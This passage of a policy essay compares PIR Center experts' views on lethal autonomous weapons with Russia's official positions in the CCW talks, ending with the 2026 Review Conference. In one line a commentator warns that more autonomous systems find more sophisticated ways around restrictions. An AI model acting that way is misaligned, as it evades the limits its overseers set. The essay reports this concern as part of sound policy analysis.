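Kozyulin wrote mainly about dangers in 2019, but in 2022 he defended autonomous weapons against a common legal objection. The difference is mostly a change of subject, since his 2019 papers dealt mainly with nuclear stability and military command. He already had doubts about a ban and an interest in the moral side before the seminar.

Kozyulin's confidence in the machines did grow, however. In 2019 he worried that neural networks' decisions could not be explained, but in 2022 he expected autonomous weapons to follow the law, perhaps better than soldiers do. Both views could be true, because a program can be accurate even if its decisions can't be explained. But if a weapon hits a school, investigators have to find out why. The published account includes no answer to his earlier worry, which he still held in 2026, when his slides listed poor explainability and hallucinations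 among the flaws that make AI dangerous in military use.

By the seminar of 2 April 2026, he was calling a ban impossible and emphasised responsibility more. AI is "merely a tool", he said, so responsibility for killing with it "lies solely with humans" (PIR Center). This partly answered the Campaign's warning that nobody would be accountable for a machine's crimes. It rules out blaming the machine but does not settle which person to blame. Kozyulin's examples were a communications operator and a trained IT specialist, neither of whom would normally order an attack. A programmer may not have foreseen what the weapon did, and a court would struggle to convict him of a war crime he neither intended nor expected.

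Yulia Tseshkovskaya, a member of the center's advisory board and a commentator at the seminar, was more worried about the technology. She had attended the 2022 seminar and concluded that states should regulate LAWS, not ban them. In 2026, the PIR Center reported, she warned that AI might mistake a civilian object for a military one, and that the more autonomous a system is, the more sophisticated the ways it finds around restrictions.

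By then, Kozyulin no longer presented dignity as the main reason for limits. The conclusions in his slides describe ethics, human rights and dignity as "taken into account but not discussed", though he may have meant this as a description of the talks in Geneva rather than as advice.

He told the audience that states can and should discuss forms of control, and in his slides he left open whether new binding rules are needed. He also called for people to keep control of the weapons, directly or indirectly, in whatever form each state prefers, and for operators to be able to halt an attack in an emergency. That last condition is hard to reconcile with his case against a ban, because an operator cannot call off a drone if jamming has cut the link to it.

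## How far did the center agree with the Russian government?

The center's authors agreed with the government on most of the issues discussed in Geneva, especially in opposing a ban on autonomous weapons. Kozyulin disagreed with the official position mainly on moral questions, and he worried about military uses of AI that Russia left out of its papers on LAWS. The center's yearbook chapter on the subject, written by a former head of the Russian delegation who had held that role for five years, stays much closer to the official position.

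### What Russia argued in Geneva

In 2016 Russia called the creation of a GGE premature, but it defended the group once it existed. Russia's 18-point *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) called the CCW the "optimal forum" and any move elsewhere counterproductive. This preference suits Russia, which can block a treaty inside the CCW but not outside it.

Russia wanted the talks to cover as few weapons as possible. Its 2018 paper, *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions*, gives the Defense Ministry's definition of an autonomous weapons system: unmanned equipment, other than munitions, that works by remote control, autonomously or both. That would cover almost any military drone. But Russia added that no existing system should count as LAWS, and it opposed discussing drones in the talks.

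A later Russian paper, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.5, defines LAWS more narrowly. As the PIR Center yearbook chapter quotes it, the term covers equipment, again excluding munitions, that performs its tasks "without any participation of the operator". A loitering munition would therefore fall outside the definition even if it chose its own targets. Kozyulin, by contrast, called the Harop, a loitering munition, a prototype of LAWS.

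The rest of the definition is also hard to satisfy. In 2018 Russia wrote that even an advanced autonomous system needs a human to program it or order its use. If that counts as participation, no weapon could meet the 2023 definition. Russia may have meant only participation after launch, but the definition does not specify this.

The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets on their own. Russia objected that this definition would include highly automated systems that armies already have. It also thought machines could sometimes do these tasks better than people, and saw little promise in returning them to people.

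Russia held that international humanitarian law already applied in full to lethal autonomous weapons systems and did not need adapting, so it opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium. In 2021 it thought even talks on rules of conduct were premature. But Russia does not always find existing law sufficient. After pagers exploded across Lebanon and Syria in September 2024, it called for binding agreements to prevent similar attacks, according to PIR Center's *Hacking the Future*.

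Much of Russia's case depends on the legal reviews of new weapons required by Article 36 of the 1977 protocol. Russia wrote in 2021 that it had a nationwide system for complying with Article 36, and it opposed a mandatory international procedure. But each state conducts its own reviews and does not have to share them with anyone outside. The PIR Center chapter concedes that the reviews have no agreed standards and that the vast majority of states have no review procedure.

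Russia also accepted that people must keep control of LAWS, provided each state could decide how. It rejected the term "meaningful human control", saying it had little relevance to law and would politicise the talks, and it doubted that anyone could devise criteria for how much control was enough. The term is vague, but so is the rule against disproportionate civilian harm, which Russia counted among the existing laws that it said made new ones unnecessary.

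In practice Russia was closer to its opponents than this suggests. In its 2021 paper, Russia said that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, area and duration of use could make it more predictable and help it comply with IHL. Supporters of a treaty also wanted such limits, but they disagreed with Russia about whether to make them compulsory.

By 2022 this left Russia somewhat isolated. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas 2023), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, compares ten proposals. Several follow a "two-tier approach", which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and regulate the others. Russia's contribution, from July 2022, describes how its forces apply existing law through training, legal advisers for commanders and legal checks on combat documents.

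That November, CCW states agreed only to "intensify" their work under much the same mandate. The 2023 session concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, a rule that adds little to IHL itself. On its last day, the meeting expelled observer states, international organisations and campaigners at Russia's insistence, according to *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (Moyes, 2023).

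### Where Kozyulin differed

The table compares Russia's 2018 and 2021 papers with what Kozyulin wrote and said between 2019 and 2026.

| Question | Russia | Kozyulin | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban | Opposed it | Called it impossible | Agreement |
| New binding rules | Opposed them | Left the question open in 2026 | Partial disagreement |
| Compliance with IHL | Autonomy can improve it | Machines may do better than people | Agreement |
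| Responsibility | Lies with people and states | Lies solely with humans | Agreement |
| Form of human control | Each state decides | Each state decides, but operators can halt an attack | Mostly agreement |
| Humanity and dignity | Not sufficient grounds for restrictions | The real reason to consider limits | Conflict |
| Existing drones | Outside the talks | Precursors of LAWS | Conflict |
| Public data on unmanned arsenals | No position | Proposed it in 2019 | Russia silent |
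| AI in nuclear and command systems | No position | Among his main worries | Russia silent |

Russia was more precise than Kozyulin about responsibility. It held that the official who gives a weapon its task and orders its use is responsible for that use, and that developers and producers can also be responsible for their part. This at least gives a court a starting point, which Kozyulin's 2026 examples did not.

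The conflict over dignity concerns the Martens Clause. Russia did not reject the clause, but argued that humanity, public conscience and human rights could not be the "absolute and sole sufficient condition" for restricting a weapon. The PIR Center chapter gives a further Russian argument, that the clause applies only to the people who program and use a weapon, because nobody can demand humanity from a machine. A supporter of a ban could accept both arguments and reply that the clause still applies, because people choose to hand the decision to a machine.

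Kozyulin's 2022 remark is hard to reconcile with Russia's position, because dignity was almost his only reason for limits. The conflict mattered little in practice, though, since he also doubted that restrictions were feasible. If he wanted only voluntary limits on use, Russia could have accepted them without changing its view of the law.

The center and the government also differed over ethics. In 2019 Kozyulin criticised the neglect of ethics in Russian arms making, while the 2021 Russian Federation paper treats ethics partly as a source of mistakes. It lists the operator's "ethical, religious or moral values", along with error and mental state, among the human factors whose harmful effects autonomous weapons could reduce. A soldier's moral values might lead him to refuse an unlawful order, though prejudice could also lead him to commit a crime. Replacing him with a machine that has no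 moral values would remove that safeguard.

His proposals for publishing data on unmanned systems do not contradict any stated Russian position. The 2018 and 2021 papers contain nothing about such data, and the GGE was an unlikely place to discuss nuclear stability or AI in headquarters. Russia wanted to keep drones out of the talks, which suggests, though this is a guess, it would not have welcomed the idea.

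Both Russia and Kozyulin used existing weapons as evidence that future ones would comply with the law. Russia wrote in 2018 that experience with highly automated systems showed they could be selective and comply with IHL, but it also insisted that these systems were not LAWS. It is reasonable to learn from similar weapons, but if they can prove that LAWS would be safe, they are probably similar enough to include in discussions of LAWS.

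The war in Ukraine has since made Russia's case harder to defend. Gerald Mako reports in *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a 120 percent rise in casualties from the year before. Some Russian drones trail a fiber-optic cable, so jamming cannot cut the pilot's control, and Russian forces have deliberately attacked civilians with them. Mako concludes that AI-assisted drones have made compliance worse. People piloted many of these drones, so his evidence is weaker on autonomy than on control. But it shows that an operator who can call off an attack may choose not to, which is a serious problem for a policy that leaves control to each state.

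### The yearbook chapter

Andrey Malov wrote the chapter on LAWS, according to PIR Center's contents page. PIR Center's biography, *Andrey Malov*, says that he worked at the Foreign Ministry from 1993 to 2018 and headed Russia's delegations to the LAWS talks from 2013 to 2018. He joined the center's advisory board in 2018. In the chapter, he refers to "Russian representatives" in the third person, although he was the chief representative for half the period it covers.

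Malov first sets out at length the worries of campaigners, scientists and the Red Cross. He then attributes the view that international humanitarian law is sufficient to "a number of delegations including the Russian Federation". In the next paragraphs he writes that it is "impossible not to agree" with the key argument, which is Russia's claim about humanity and public conscience. He warns in his own voice that the concept of meaningful human control would politicise the discussion. He calls states that want a ban, among them Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, "radically minded".

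Some of these passages nearly reproduce the 2021 Russian Federation paper, including its warning about dividing weapons into good and bad and its remark that the GGE's "added value" depends on practical use. Malov had left the ministry three years before that paper. He may have copied it, or the ministry may have reused language from his time there. The phrase about good and bad weapons was already in the April 2018 paper, when he still headed the delegation.

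Malov showed some impatience with the talks. He wrote that they largely lacked a goal and that nobody wanted a long and inconclusive process. He suggested a set of best practices or recommendations as a realistic result, which Russia could accept because they would not be binding.

Malov's account of Russia's allies is less reliable. He wrote that Russia, China and India jointly opposed any binding instrument "until the last moment", but he cited no Chinese or Indian document. In a working paper of July 2022, China proposed prohibiting unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulating acceptable ones. Anand and Puscas count this among the proposals calling for new law. China also warned that general prohibitions could harm legitimate defence, so its position was far from the campaigners', but it did not share Russia's opposition to a binding instrument. The chapter gives no evidence of India's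 position beyond Malov's own statement, though he had attended the early talks and may well be right.

The United States would have been a better example, since in March 2022 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing non-binding principles and good practices that each state would apply through its own system. Even these six differed from Russia in tone, because their proposal emphasises the Martens Clause.

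### Shared judgment or dependence?

The center's authors may have agreed with the government because they independently found the official arguments convincing, or because the center depended on the ministry and its circle. Malov's agreement needs little explanation, since he had helped make the policy and went on defending it after he retired. His chapter is therefore poor evidence of what an outside expert would have concluded.

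Kozyulin's case is a better test of whether dependence on the government explains such agreement. In 2018, when he still worked for the center, he doubted that a ban was possible, so his later job at the ministry's Diplomatic Academy cannot explain that view. The American proposal shows that the view was not peculiar to Russia. After joining the academy, he called dignity the real reason for limits, which is the opposite of what one would expect if he were simply dependent on the ministry. His 2026 formula for human control is almost exactly Russia's from 2021. By then he may have been convinced, or cautious, or just using the wording of the diplomats around him.

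The center's ties to the Foreign Ministry make its dependence on the ministry plausible but do not prove it. PIR Center's *Security Index Yearbook 2024-2025 Global Edition* includes work by Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister. The rector of MGIMO heads the yearbook's editorial board, which also has members from India, Egypt and Brazil.

Better evidence of dependence would be the center's authors changing their position after the government changed its own, without a new argument. Russia's position has barely changed since 2016, so this has not been tested. Funding agreements, officials' comments on drafts, or a rejected article in favour of a treaty would also help. The center did publish Wareham's case for a ban in 2016, but as a guest's speech, years before the wartime limits on criticism.

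There is little sign that the center influenced policy. Russia's 2018 and 2021 papers contain neither of Kozyulin's distinctive ideas, which were using dignity as a ground for limits and publishing data. The 2018 paper credits its requirements for a definition to unnamed "Russian experts", who could have included someone from the center. The center and the government certainly had chances to talk. At the Red Cross round table in 2021, Kozyulin shared a session with Ekaterina Lapikhina, a ministry lawyer who took part in the GGE. PIR Center's *Belousov, Andrey I* lists Andrey Belousov, an ambassador-at-large with CCW expertise, among the center's experts. But the clearest case of borrowing went the other way, in Malov's chapter, which uses the government's language in a publication of the center.

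### Russia at the 2026 Review Conference

Russia held the same position as pressure for a treaty grew. The Russian Federation (2024) told CCW members that it would continue the talks under a "discussion mandate", meaning without negotiating. In September 2025, 42 states declared a "need for urgent action" to regulate the weapons (Creutz, 2026, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*). The following month, Russia repeated at the UN General Assembly that moving the subject out of the CCW would be counterproductive.

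The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over observers' rights, described in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda that day. Later in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). About a dozen states wanted it within a year.

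Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the majority then gave up one element after another to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both points, and delegates said its head of delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

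News outlets reported the result differently. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, calls it a collapse. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported that 128 countries had agreed to prepare an instrument within two years to regulate LAWS. It quoted the conference's president as expecting the instrument to specify which weapons should be banned and which regulated.

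The two verbs differ less than one would expect from the argument over them, since CCW states had already told the GGE in 2021 to "elaborate" possible measures by consensus. The GGE now has to elaborate an instrument, with a target date, which is a little more than Russia had wanted to concede in earlier years. But the instrument may contain no legal obligations, and Russia can block any version that does.
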